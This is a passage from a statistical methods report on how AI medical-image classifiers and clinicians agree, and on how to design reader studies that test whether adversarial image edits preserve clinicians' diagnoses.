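| No both times | 94 | 48 |
| Yes, then no | 2 | 2 |
| No, then yes | 2 | 2 |
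| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Kappa and AC1, a statistic that Kilem Gwet devised, both subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. For kappa, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of "yes" answers in the two readings. With the rare finding, both shares are 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or 0.48. With the common finding, both shares are 0.5, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.92.

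For AC1, chance agreement is

2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two shares. With the rare finding, this is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.077, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077), or 0.96. With the common finding, chance agreement is again 0.5, so AC1 equals kappa.

Kappa and AC1 define chance agreement differently. Kappa assumes that a reader answering by chance would say "yes" as often as the real reader did. Two readings that each contain 4 "yes" answers in random places would agree on about 92 of the 100 X-rays, so by kappa's standard, agreeing on 96 is only slightly better than chance. AC1 assumes that only some answers are guesses and that guesses agree half the time. It estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), which is 100% when "yes" and "no" are equally common but only 15% with the rare finding. We cannot tell from the readings alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

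When a finding is rare, neither statistic is a good summary for a safety test. The clinician first read four X-rays as positive, then read two of those as negative after the edit. An AC1 of 0.96 does not reveal this loss. Kappa is more sensitive to it, but unstable. If one more positive reading changed to negative, kappa would fall from 0.48 to 0.26, while AC1 would fall only to 0.95. Researchers should therefore publish the four counts, from which anyone can calculate either statistic.

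The same pattern occurs in real studies. For spondylolysis, a defect in the bony arch of a vertebra, Zanchi and colleagues found raw agreement of 99.3% between radiologists but a kappa of 0.54. Verbal labels for kappa make the problem worse. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, 0.48 is "moderate" and 0.92 is "almost perfect", although the clinician in the example changed four answers in each case.

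### How precise 96 out of 100 is

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of how often a clinician's reading would change. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* independent cases:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 96 out of 100, the interval runs from about 90% to 98%, so the true rate of changed readings could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

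The interval is too narrow if the cases are not independent. Suppose the 100 X-rays come from 25 patients with four images each. A clinician who is unsure about one of a patient's images will probably be unsure about the others. If the correlation within patients is 0.5, the 100 images carry about as much information as 40 independent ones (100/(1 + 3 × 0.5)), and the interval widens to about 85% to 99%. Zanchi and colleagues had this problem because each scan showed several vertebrae. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random samples drawn from the data, with repeats allowed. They drew whole patients rather than single vertebrae, so each patient's readings stayed together.

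Formulas of this kind don't account for differences between clinicians. If one clinician made all 100 readings, the interval applies only to how that clinician would read more X-rays of the same sort.

### Digital X-rays and photographs of the films

*Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, 2024) measured how an ordinary image change, photographing a printed X-ray with a smartphone, affects a classifier and radiologists. The classifier, qXR, and two radiologists read both versions of chest X-rays from 1,278 people in a tuberculosis screening project in Bihar, India, looking for signs of the disease. The team included employees of Qure.ai, which makes qXR. The numbers of changed answers in the table were calculated from the published counts and percentages.

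| Reader | Changed answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 121 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Radiologist 1 | 302 | 76.4% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Radiologist 2 | 94 | 92.6% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Kappa and AC1 are almost the same here because qXR and the radiologists' panel each marked roughly half of the X-rays as positive. The choice of clinician matters much more than the choice of statistic. The classifier looks very stable compared with Radiologist 1, but Radiologist 2, who was more experienced, changed fewer answers than the classifier did.

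The radiologists' changes are also harder to interpret. The radiologists read each version only once, so some of Radiologist 1's 302 changes may be ordinary variation that had nothing to do with the photographs.

Ridhi and colleagues conclude that there was no statistically significant difference in the classifier's output, although its answer flipped on 9.5% of the pairs. McNemar's test, one of the tests behind this conclusion, compares the number of flips in each direction. The classifier changed 57 answers from positive to negative and 64 from negative to positive, so the totals barely changed, with 735 positives on the digital images and 742 on the photographs. The test therefore shows that photographing the films did not noticeably shift the classifier towards "yes" or "no", but it cannot show that individual patients got the same answer.

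The classifier flipped more often on X-rays that the radiologists also found difficult. It flipped on 77 of the 466 pairs (16.5%) where the two radiologists' four readings were not unanimous, but on only 44 of the other 812 (5.4%). A safety test that includes only clear-cut cases would probably find fewer flips than one with a normal mix of patients.

A flip can also bring a classifier closer to clinicians. With the panel's majority reading of the digital images as the fixed reference, the classifier agreed with the panel on 1,118 of the digital images and 1,091 of the photographs. It flipped on 121 pairs, so 74 flips must have moved it away from the panel's reading and 47 towards it. These figures measure agreement with radiologists rather than accuracy, because the comparison did not include laboratory tests for tuberculosis.

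### Who is right when a classifier and a clinician disagree

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard that does not depend on the readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) used biopsies to confirm all the cancers, and biopsies or two years of follow-up to establish which women had none. Seventeen radiologists in Singapore, including four consultants, read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read every case first without help and then with the output of an AI system, FxMammo. The published disagreement counts fit the accuracy figures only for the second round, so they describe consultants who had seen the AI's output. These consultants agreed with the AI on 84.1% of readings. The table shows whether the consultant or the AI was right in the other 319 readings.

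| | AI right | Consultant right |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 157 | 66 |
| Women without cancer | 17 | 79 |
| All disagreements | 174 | 145 |

The AI was right in 54.5% of its disagreements with consultants. A test that used the consultants' readings as the truth would have counted all 174 of those correct answers as errors, including 157 readings in which the AI detected a cancer that the consultant missed.

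The 54.5% figure does not show that the AI is more reliable than a consultant. It excludes cases in which a consultant agreed with the AI because of seeing its output. If the disagreements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 49% to 60%, but the true interval is wider because the 319 readings came from only 145 women. The figure also depends on the share of women with cancer. When a woman had no cancer, the consultants were right in 79 of 96 disagreements.

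Suppose the readers and the AI kept the same error rates in a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer. In 10,000 readings, the AI would be right in about 16 disagreements over women with cancer and 168 over women without it, and the consultants would be right in about 7 and 782. The share of disagreements in which the AI was right would fall to 19%, although its ability had not changed. These counts also treat all errors equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

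Rising agreement among clinicians doesn't prove that their readings are better either. When the consultants could see the AI's output, their kappa with one another rose from 0.66 to 0.71 and their accuracy from 82.3% to 83.9%, though neither change was statistically significant. Readers who see the same suggestion may agree more often partly because they adopt the same mistakes.

A model can give consistent answers that are almost always wrong. In the repeat runs by Güzel and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently answered that no Swan–Ganz catheter was present, and in the main test it missed 118 of the 120 catheters. Its kappa between runs for this device was 0.00, because kappa discounts the agreement expected when a reader nearly always gives the same answer. If one run contains a single "yes" and another contains none, kappa is 0. If neither contains a "yes", kappa is undefined because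 the formula divides 0 by 0.

### Whether two observers make the same errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure whether their mistakes coincide. Researchers mark each answer as right or wrong and calculate kappa on those marks. If the observers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is

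p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two observers were each 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of cases and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The table shows how error consistency changes with the number of errors they share in 100 cases.

| Errors shared | Both right | Only one right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
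| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

For a yes-or-no question, two observers who are both wrong give the same answer, so error consistency and ordinary kappa use the same raw agreement and differ only in the chance term. Suppose half of the patients are diseased and both observers are 90% accurate in each group, with unrelated errors. Ordinary kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.64, because both observers are usually correct. Error consistency is 0, because they share no more errors than expected by chance. A fairly high kappa between a classifier and a radiologist is therefore weak evidence that they find the same cases difficult.

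Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks on pictures of everyday objects. The networks' errors overlapped strongly with one another's. But on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's little more than expected by chance. Shared errors would not have proved that networks and people work the same way. Two observers may both miss a nodule because it is faint, even if one looks for edges and the other for brightness.

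More recent networks are much more accurate, but their errors still differ from people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on everyday pictures with unusual distortions, such as images rebuilt from mosaic tiles. The best models matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best people, but error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4.

Differences in accuracy limit how high error consistency can go. If exactly one observer is perfect, it is always 0. Suppose a clinician is 90% accurate and an adversarial edit reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 40%. Even if the classifier is wrong on every case the clinician gets wrong, the two are both right or both wrong on only 50% of cases, against 42% expected by chance. Error consistency therefore cannot exceed (0.50 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.14. A fall in error consistency after an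 edit may reflect only the classifier's lower accuracy, which the accuracy figures already show.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found that many published differences between models were too small for the data to support. They bootstrapped the results of an earlier comparison of 52 models with people. This supported the broad conclusion that people were more consistent with one another than models were with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have ranked second in error consistency with people.

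In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images for each observer and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%, because very accurate observers make too few errors to compare. Medical reader studies often have fewer images and more accurate observers than this. Two radiologists who are 95% accurate on 200 X-rays make only ten errors each, so one more shared error can change the result considerably.

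### The agreement lost when one reading is replaced

Obuchowski and colleagues developed the equivalence index to test whether a new imaging method can replace a standard one without making readers disagree more. For yes-or-no findings or categories, it is

index = (agreement of two readers who both use the standard method) − (agreement when one of them uses the new method)

A positive index means the new method has reduced agreement, and a negative one means agreement has increased. The index does not require a reference standard, and it allows for readers disagreeing even on identical images.

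Zanchi and colleagues used this index to compare their two sets of MRI images. For small abnormalities in the bone marrow, two radiologists agreed on 91.73% of vertebrae when both used the standard images and on 90.73% when one used the simplified set, so the index was 1.00 percentage point. For wear at the edges of the vertebrae, it was −0.73 points. None of the eight findings had an index above 1 point, and the researchers had decided to accept anything below 5. Their published intervals are less informative. The interval for bone marrow runs from −1.27 to 1.20, so it is centred near 0 instead of on 1.00, the difference between the agreement rates.

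Researchers can adapt the index to edited images by treating the edit as the new method. They can also replace one reader with a classifier, on edited or unedited images. The percentages below are invented.

| What is replaced | Agreement before | Agreement after | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician's original image, by an edited one | Two clinicians, both with originals: 88% | One with the original, one with the edited image: 86% | 2 points |
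| One clinician, by a classifier | Two clinicians, both with originals: 88% | Clinician and classifier, both with originals: 85% | 3 points |
| The classifier's original image, by an edited one | Clinician and classifier, both with originals: 85% | Clinician with the original, classifier with the edited image: 45% | 40 points |

In this example, the edit hardly affects agreement between clinicians but greatly reduces the classifier's agreement with them. This is the pattern expected when many edits cause a divergence.

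An index near 0 can be misleading if clinicians disagreed heavily to begin with. Suppose each clinician has a probability *q* of answering "yes" to an original image and *r* to the edited version, independently of the others. The index for that image is then

(q − r)(2q − 1)

If clinicians are evenly split on the original, *q* is 0.5 and the index is 0 whatever the edit does. An edit that makes a doubtful finding obvious produces a negative index. For example, if the edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.95, agreement rises from 68% to 77% and the index is −9 points, although the edit has changed what clinicians see. Researchers should therefore also report how many positive readings each version received.

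For measurements such as angles or ages, the index uses squared differences instead of agreement:

index = (average squared difference, new against standard) − (average squared difference, standard against standard)

A positive value again means that the replacement made readings differ more. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* (Handa, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared two X-ray views for measuring the slope of young children's hip sockets. The average squared difference was 10.1 when readers used the same view and 14.4 when they used different views. The agreement index is the difference between these averages, 4.3, and its square root is 2.07°, below the 3° limit that the researchers had set. The typical difference between readings (the square root of the average squared difference) rose by less than 2.07°, from 3.2° to 3.8°,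 because separate sources of error add as squares.

In *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues (2023) used an AI system in place of a reader. Three doctors and the system estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. For the 243 children in the age range the system was designed for, the index was −14.3 (95% interval −27.6 to −1.1), so the system differed from the doctors less than they differed from one another. The researchers, one of whom worked for the system's maker, conclude that it was interchangeable with the doctors for both boys and girls. But the interval for boys was −26.0 to 12.7, so for them the system may have differed from the doctors more than the doctors differed from one another.

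A system can get a negative index by giving the middle answer, even when that answer is wrong, so a negative index does not mean that the system is better than the doctors it replaces. Suppose three doctors estimate a child's bone age at 100, 106 and 112 months, and the system estimates 106. The system's average squared difference from the doctors is 24, while the doctors' average squared difference from one another is 72, so the index is −48 whether or not 106 is correct. A system that has learned from many doctors' readings may often give the middle answer.

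### Scores and what a threshold hides

A yes-or-no answer discards most of the information in a classifier's score. In the study of photographed films, the median score was 0.72 on both the digital images and the photographs, but the two scores for the same patient differed by 0.09 on average. Half of the differences were 0.03 or less, so a smaller number of large changes raised the average. Neither the median scores nor the 121 flips show how large those changes were or which patients they affected.

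Thresholds also make some tests less sensitive. The classifier's AUROC, judged against the panel's readings of the digital images, was 0.951 on those images and 0.937 on the photographs. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in the classifier's yes-or-no agreement with the panel were not. Ridhi and colleagues think the fall in AUROC is probably too small to matter clinically, which is reasonable for ordinary photographs. In a test of adversarial edits, a small average fall could still be a warning if a few patients' scores changed greatly.

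Yes-or-no answers can hide changes in a clinician's opinion. A radiologist who shifts from "almost certainly pneumonia" to "possibly pneumonia" may answer "yes" both times, so the study records no change. Asking for a confidence rating would reveal the shift. For ordered categories such as absent, mild, moderate and severe, weighted kappa counts ratings that are close together as partial agreement. With linear weights, "absent" against "mild" counts as two-thirds of an agreement, and "absent" against "severe" counts as none.

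Three common measures compare scores directly, and the bone age study used all of them. The mean absolute difference between the AI system and the average of the three doctors was 6.0 months. The mean difference, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel, was only 1.7 months. Bland–Altman limits of agreement show how far apart individual readings can be:

mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)

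If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within these limits. Here the limits were −13.1 and 16.6 months, so the system could differ from the doctors by more than a year for an individual child, despite its small average error.

The third measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), is the share of all the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between patients:

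ICC = (variance between patients) / (variance between patients + variance from readers and error)

The ICC between the system and the doctors' average was 0.99, partly because the ages ranged widely. For example, if readers and error together contribute a variance of 60 square months, and the patients' true values have a standard deviation of 60 months, the ICC is 3,600/3,660, or 0.98. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the ICC is 144/204, or 0.71, even though the readers are just as precise. An ICC from one group of patients is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

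Within one group, the ICC is still useful for comparing kinds of agreement. In the hip study by Handa and colleagues, each reader's ICC with their own earlier measurements was between 0.845 and 0.898, while the ICC between readers was 0.783 for one view and 0.807 for the other. The researchers averaged each reader's two measurements before comparing readers, which probably narrowed the gap by removing some of the error.

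### Agreement about where the disease is

A classifier and a radiologist can both answer "yes" while looking at different places. If a radiologist sees a nodule in the right lung and the classifier responds to a shadow in the left, a comparison of their answers counts this as agreement. When both mark regions, researchers can measure the overlap in two closely related ways:

Dice = 2 × (shared area) / (sum of the two areas)

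IoU = (shared area) / (total area that either covers)

IoU and Dice scores both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Suppose a radiologist draws a square 10 mm wide around a nodule, and the classifier draws a square of the same size 5 mm to the side. The squares overlap on 50 mm² and together cover 150 mm², so the IoU is 0.33 and the Dice score is 0.50. If both squares were 40 mm wide, the same 5 mm shift would give an IoU of 0.78 and a Dice score of 0.88. A given shift therefore lowers overlap scores more for small lesions, and an average over lesions of different sizes can change even if only the mix of sizes changes.

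When neither reader marks anything, both scores are undefined because the formulas divide 0 by 0. Some programs record this as perfect overlap, which raises the average in a set with many healthy patients. It is clearer to count these cases separately and to calculate overlap only where at least one reader marked a region.

A simpler method is to compare answers for each anatomical area. Zanchi and colleagues recorded findings separately for each vertebra and joint, so two radiologists who reported a defect at different levels of the spine counted as disagreeing. Dividing the image also adds many areas where no radiologist finds anything abnormal, which raises raw agreement. The 99.3% agreement on spondylolysis came from ten places in each patient, nearly all of them normal.

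## How to run a reader study in a safety test

In a reader study, clinicians read a set of medical images under controlled conditions. A safety test needs a reader study to support any claim that an edit to an image preserved the diagnosis. Each step in the design guards against a particular error.

### The claim and the three versions of each image

Researchers should first write down the claim they want to test, naming the edit and its strength, the classifier and its threshold, the finding, and the kind of clinician. An example is that an edit flips a classifier's answer on pneumothorax, while radiologists change their answers no more often than they would without the edit. Writing this down prevents researchers from testing one claim and reporting another. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes edits to microscope images of breast tissue as imperceptible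 to trained pathologists, but the study's pathologist judged only whether each image contained tumour, not whether an edit was visible.

The same plan should specify in advance the findings, the subgroups, the number of readers and the largest acceptable change in readings. Otherwise, researchers can try several analyses and report the one that looks best.

Researchers then prepare the original, a control and an edited version of each image. They make the control by running the image through the same software without searching for a wrong answer. If the edit changes pixels directly, they can instead make the control by moving the same changes to random positions, as Bortsova and colleagues did.

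A control re-read is a second reading of an original or a control image, and it shows how often readings change without an adversarial edit. Researchers might otherwise attribute a clinician's ordinary inconsistency to the edit. It is best to include some untouched originals among the re-reads, because the processing applied to controls can also hide a finding, such as the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

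Foote and colleagues included such re-reads, which are rare in this research. Their pathologist read 20 original images twice and the 20 edited versions twice. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the originals on the first reading and 18 on the second, and in 18 of the edited images both times. The edits had no visible effect on the totals, but the totals don't show whether individual readings stayed the same. The pathologist missed three originals the first time and two the second, and so may have changed as few as one answer or as many as five. All 20 images contained tumour, so the test also could not detect false alarms.

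### Blinding and the gap between readings

Readers should not know which version of an image they are looking at, what the classifier's output was or what other readers said. A reader who knows that an image is edited may search it more carefully or distrust what it shows, and one who sees the classifier's output may adopt it.

Readers who know that a study includes edited images may look for tampering and dismiss a mass as an artefact. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists knew that a computer had modified some of the mammograms. They rated the likelihood of cancer in each image and said whether it was real or modified. Their cancer ratings may therefore differ from those they would give in ordinary practice. Asking for diagnoses first, and about tampering only in a later session, avoids this problem.

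Readers who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes an edit look harmless. In the 2018 mammography study, 40 of the 60 images were originals and modified versions of the same mammograms, so the radiologists could have recognised one version after seeing the other. Handa and colleagues left at least four weeks between readings of the same hip X-rays. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) left eight weeks and put the images in a new random order.

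Half of the readers should see the edited version before the original. If everyone sees the original first, changes caused by practice or fatigue could look like an effect of the edit. In Pauling and colleagues' study, seven radiologists read all the images without AI and then all of them with it, so practice may explain part of their improvement. A short practice set also helps. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, each reader's first 20 of 740 exams served as practice, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

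### Why one reader is not enough

*CT-GAN* argues that three radiologists were enough for its study because they largely agreed, so adding more would probably not have changed the results. This is reasonable for an edit as large as adding or removing a cancer, but less convincing for subtle edits, where the result may depend on one person's habits.

Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, tested whether radiologists have stable biases of their own. In the first experiment, 13 radiologists saw a simulated tumour against a real mammogram for half a second, then adjusted another shape until it matched the one they remembered. The researchers split each radiologist's trials in half and compared the errors for the same shapes. The errors correlated at 0.37 within a radiologist and 0.22 between radiologists.

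In the second experiment, seven radiologists rated how real 100 CT images looked, half of them generated by a GAN. They rated some of the images twice. A radiologist's errors correlated at 0.56 with their own errors on the repeated images and at 0.22 with other radiologists' errors.

Dividing the correlation between radiologists by the correlation within them gives a rough estimate of how much of the repeatable error they shared. The estimate is 59% (0.22/0.37) in the first experiment and 39% (0.22/0.56) in the second. The rest of the repeatable error came from each radiologist's personal biases. Having one radiologist read the same images again would average out momentary lapses but not these biases, so other readers are needed to reveal them.

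Training doesn't seem to remove such biases. Untrained students matched the tumour shapes about as precisely as the radiologists did, but the students' personal errors were less consistent (correlation 0.30). Neither task involved a diagnosis, and the groups were small. The study makes it plausible that radiologists also differ in how they respond to a subtle edit, but it did not measure this.

The readers should have different levels of experience and, if possible, come from different hospitals. Pauling and colleagues recruited five consultants and two trainees from five institutions. If all the readers are senior specialists from one department, the results may not apply to junior doctors who read X-rays at night.

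### Which images to include and what to ask

Readers should see a random sample of all the edited images, including those that failed to fool the classifier. Suppose a classifier changes its prediction on 60 of 100 edited images, and a clinician changes 9 readings among those 60 and 1 among the other 40. The true rates of change are 60% for the classifier and 10% for the clinician. If the clinician had read only the successful edits, the rates would have been 100% and 15%. Researchers who need to study successful edits closely can include more of them and then weight the results to match the full set.

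Foote and colleagues used only images that the classifier had labeled correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Their edits to single images always succeeded, so this excluded only images that the classifier had mislabeled before the edit. But pathologists may well find those images difficult too.

For each image, readers should give a separate answer for every finding in the claim. Asking only whether the diagnosis changed leaves it unclear whether a new opinion on a minor finding counts. Readers can also rate their confidence. In the breast screening study, they gave each breast a probability of cancer from 0% to 100%.

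Researchers should analyse clinically different groups separately, as Makino and colleagues did with microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions. They need to choose the groups beforehand and include enough diseased patients in each.

Where a reference standard exists, it shows whether a change made the reading better or worse. It must be independent of the classifier and the readers. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study of the same name in which an AI system and 11 radiologists read X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. The study used the majority opinion as the reference standard and counted the AI's answers towards it, so the AI was partly graded against its own answers. About 84% of the findings were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have been right about 84% of the time.

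A panel of radiologists is a better reference standard when its members have more information than the readers. Pauling and colleagues' panel of two consultants knew why each child had been X-rayed and could see earlier images, which the seven readers could not.

### Excess divergence

Clinicians sometimes change their readings without an edit, and a classifier may flip on a harmlessly processed image. Excess divergence subtracts both of these background rates:

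excess divergence = (F<sub>edited</sub> − F<sub>control</sub>) − (R<sub>edited</sub> − R<sub>control</sub>)

*F* is the share of images on which the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original. *R* is the share on which a clinician's reading differs from their first reading of the original. This calculation is this report's own proposal, not a published standard.

Suppose a classifier flips on 60% of edited images and 3% of controls, while clinicians change 10% of their readings on edited images and 8% on controls. The classifier's excess over controls is 57 points and the clinicians' is 2, so the excess divergence is 55 points. Comparing 60% with 10% would give 50 points, because it counts all the clinicians' inconsistency as an effect of the edit.

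A high excess divergence does not prove that the edit preserved the diagnosis. If the classifier flipped on 95% of edited images and 3% of controls, and clinicians changed 45% and 8% of their readings, the excess divergence would also be 55 points (92 − 37), even though the edit had clearly altered what clinicians saw. The clinicians' excess therefore needs its own limit, and researchers should publish all four rates.

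The rate at which clinicians change their answers on controls also has to be fairly low. Clinicians who guessed would change about half their yes-or-no answers on any version, so their excess would be near zero whatever the edit did.

### An interval when readers and cases repeat

If five clinicians each read edited images from 200 patients, the resulting 1,000 readings are not independent, because some patients may be difficult for every clinician and one clinician may be inconsistent throughout. Joslyn and colleagues found this problem in the veterinary study, which used a test that assumes independence to analyse more than 16,000 findings from 50 animals. They recommend methods that account for repeated readers and cases, such as bootstrapping or generalised estimating equations, a form of regression for correlated data.

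To bootstrap the excess divergence, a program would:

1. Draw as many readers as the study had, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Draw the same number of patients as in the study in the same way, keeping all versions of a patient's images and all their readings together, including the classifier's.
3. Calculate the excess divergence from this new sample.
4. Repeat the process several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

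Resampling patients alone gives a confidence interval that applies only to the readers in the study. Handa and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples, so their result describes their four readers better than it describes doctors in general.

Resampling works poorly with few readers. Suppose the five clinicians' excesses are −3, 0, 1, 4 and 8 points, with an average of 2. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for that average.

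| Method | Interval for the clinicians' excess |
|---|---|
| Treat all readings as independent | −0.5 to 4.5 points |
| Resample the five clinicians | −1 to 5 points |
| Use the spread of the five values, with a correction for having only five | −3.2 to 7.2 points |

The third method uses the *t* distribution and takes the average plus or minus 2.78 times the standard deviation (4.2) divided by √5. It is the safest of the three here because five values are too few to estimate well how much clinicians vary. Adding patients would make each clinician's value more precise but wouldn't show how other clinicians differ.

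The excess divergence of 55 points would have an interval of very roughly 47 to 63 in this study. The edit therefore clearly affects the classifier much more than the clinicians, but whether it preserved the clinicians' readings is much less certain.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The interval of −3.2 to 7.2 points includes zero, so the edit had no statistically significant effect on the clinicians. But it also includes 7 points, so the edit may have changed an extra 7 readings in every 100. A small enough study will usually find no significant difference even if the edit does real harm. Joslyn and colleagues object to the veterinary study for this reason, because it treated the AI and the best radiologist as equivalent when the difference between them was not significant (*p* ≈ 0.08).

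An equivalence test starts by assuming the opposite, that the edit changes readings by an unacceptable amount. Researchers set a margin, the largest excess they would accept, and conclude that readings were preserved only if the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of 5 points, the five clinicians' results would fail. If 12 clinicians had the same average and spread, the interval would be −0.7 to 4.7 and the results would pass. The five clinicians' results would also pass if researchers wrongly treated all the readings as independent.

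Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise they could choose a margin of 8 points after finding an upper limit of 7.2. Handa and colleagues set theirs at 3°, which is about 10% of the normal hip socket angle at birth. It is also smaller than the measurement errors of 4.5° and 5° that earlier researchers had accepted. The upper limit of their result was 2.34°, so they could conclude that the two X-ray views were interchangeable for this measurement.

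### Who should set the margin

Handa and colleagues agreed on the margin among themselves. This is a bigger problem in a safety test, where the people running it may want a particular result. Researchers who want to show that their attack preserves diagnoses benefit from a wide margin for clinicians, while a company that wants its classifier to pass benefits from a wide margin for flips. Clinicians who act on the readings and patients affected by them should help set both margins, and the researchers should publish their reasons for the margins before the study begins.

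Missed cancers and false alarms usually need separate margins. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. If an edit makes clinicians miss an extra 5% of cancers, they miss 5 more. If it also causes false alarms in an extra 1% of healthy women, 99 more women are called back. Someone who considers one missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms would find these harms almost equal (100 against 99). At a ratio of 100 to 1, the missed cancers would be about five times as bad as the false alarms.

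That ratio depends on how people value a delayed diagnosis compared with the worry and biopsies that follow a false alarm, so statistics can't determine it. The calculation should also use the share of patients who have the disease where the classifier will be used. In a reader study with 100 diseased and 100 healthy women, the same edit would cause 5 extra missed cancers and only 1 extra false alarm.

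### How the published studies compare

| Study | Readers | Control for ordinary changes | What readers knew | Question asked | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Apparently 1 | None reported | Not reported | Diagnostic interpretation | Probably successful edits only |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | No repeated diagnoses | Asked to judge whether images were real | Real, not real or unsure | Random sample |
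| Makino and colleagues | 10 | Unblurred exams, but no re-reads | Not reported | Malignant or not, for each breast | Random blur level for each exam |
| Cooke and colleagues | 2, on different images | None | Not told which disease had been requested | Diseases present | All edited images, no originals |
| *CT-GAN* | 3 | Authentic scans, but no re-reads | Purpose hidden for the first 80 scans, then disclosed for 20 | Lung nodules over 3 mm | Altered and authentic scans |
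| *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* | 3 | Originals, but no re-reads | Some images were modified | Likelihood of cancer, and real or modified | Random sample, originals with visible masses |
| Foote and colleagues | 1 | Both versions read twice | Not told the original labels | Tumour or not | Successful edits only |

None of these studies reports all four rates needed to calculate excess divergence. Foote and colleagues came closest on re-reads, but they used one pathologist and published only totals. Several had other aims, such as checking whether generated images looked real, so the gaps matter mainly when someone cites the studies as evidence that clinicians' diagnoses stayed the same.

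### Agreement as a pass criterion

A regulator or hospital could require a classifier to agree with clinicians on unedited images, edited ones or both. This would guard against classifiers that change their answer when no clinician can see a reason. Nobody can easily tell whether to trust the new answer, and an attacker may be able to cause such changes deliberately. Clinicians' readings are also available for findings that have no independent test.

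But the criterion can penalise a classifier for correct findings. It would have done so in the Singapore mammography study, where the AI detected cancers that consultants missed. It would also reward a classifier that had learned to miss the same cancers as the consultants.

Pauling and colleagues' results suggest that differences between an AI's errors and radiologists' errors can be useful even when the AI is the weaker reader. The AI was right on 74.8% of examinations, while the radiologists were right on 83.4% without the AI's output and 90.7% with it. The average number of images they wrongly marked as showing a fracture fell from 31.7 to 13.6. The AI raised 31 false alarms, so many of them were probably on different images from the radiologists'. An AI that made exactly the same errors as the radiologists could not have helped them in this way.

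Radiologists missed an average of 47.1 of the 206 individual fractures when they used the AI, up from 41.4 without it. The AI missed 80, and some radiologists may have removed correct marks because the AI had not marked the same place.

Disagreement between clinicians and the classifier is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a failure. Pauling and colleagues distinguished two kinds of cases: those in which the AI was right and at least five of the seven radiologists were wrong, and those in which the reverse was true. A safety test could do the same, using a reference standard to decide which disagreements count against the classifier.

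Excess divergence avoids part of the problem because it compares the classifier's answers with the ones it gave before the edit. A classifier that detects cancers clinicians miss can pass if its answers stay the same. But it could still fail unfairly if the edit removed a real sign of disease that clinicians cannot see. A classifier that answered "no" to every image would never change its answer, so accuracy has to be tested along with stability.

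### Cost and sparse designs

One objection to these steps is that they take too much of clinicians' time. In *CT-GAN*, the radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. At that pace, five radiologists reading three versions of 200 scans would need 500 hours in total, and the gaps between versions would add at least two months to the study.

Sparse designs reduce the number of readings by giving each reader only some of the versions. Makino and colleagues, for example, needed 7,200 readings. If all ten radiologists had read every exam at every blur level, the study would have needed 64,800. The table compares three designs for 200 patients and five readers.

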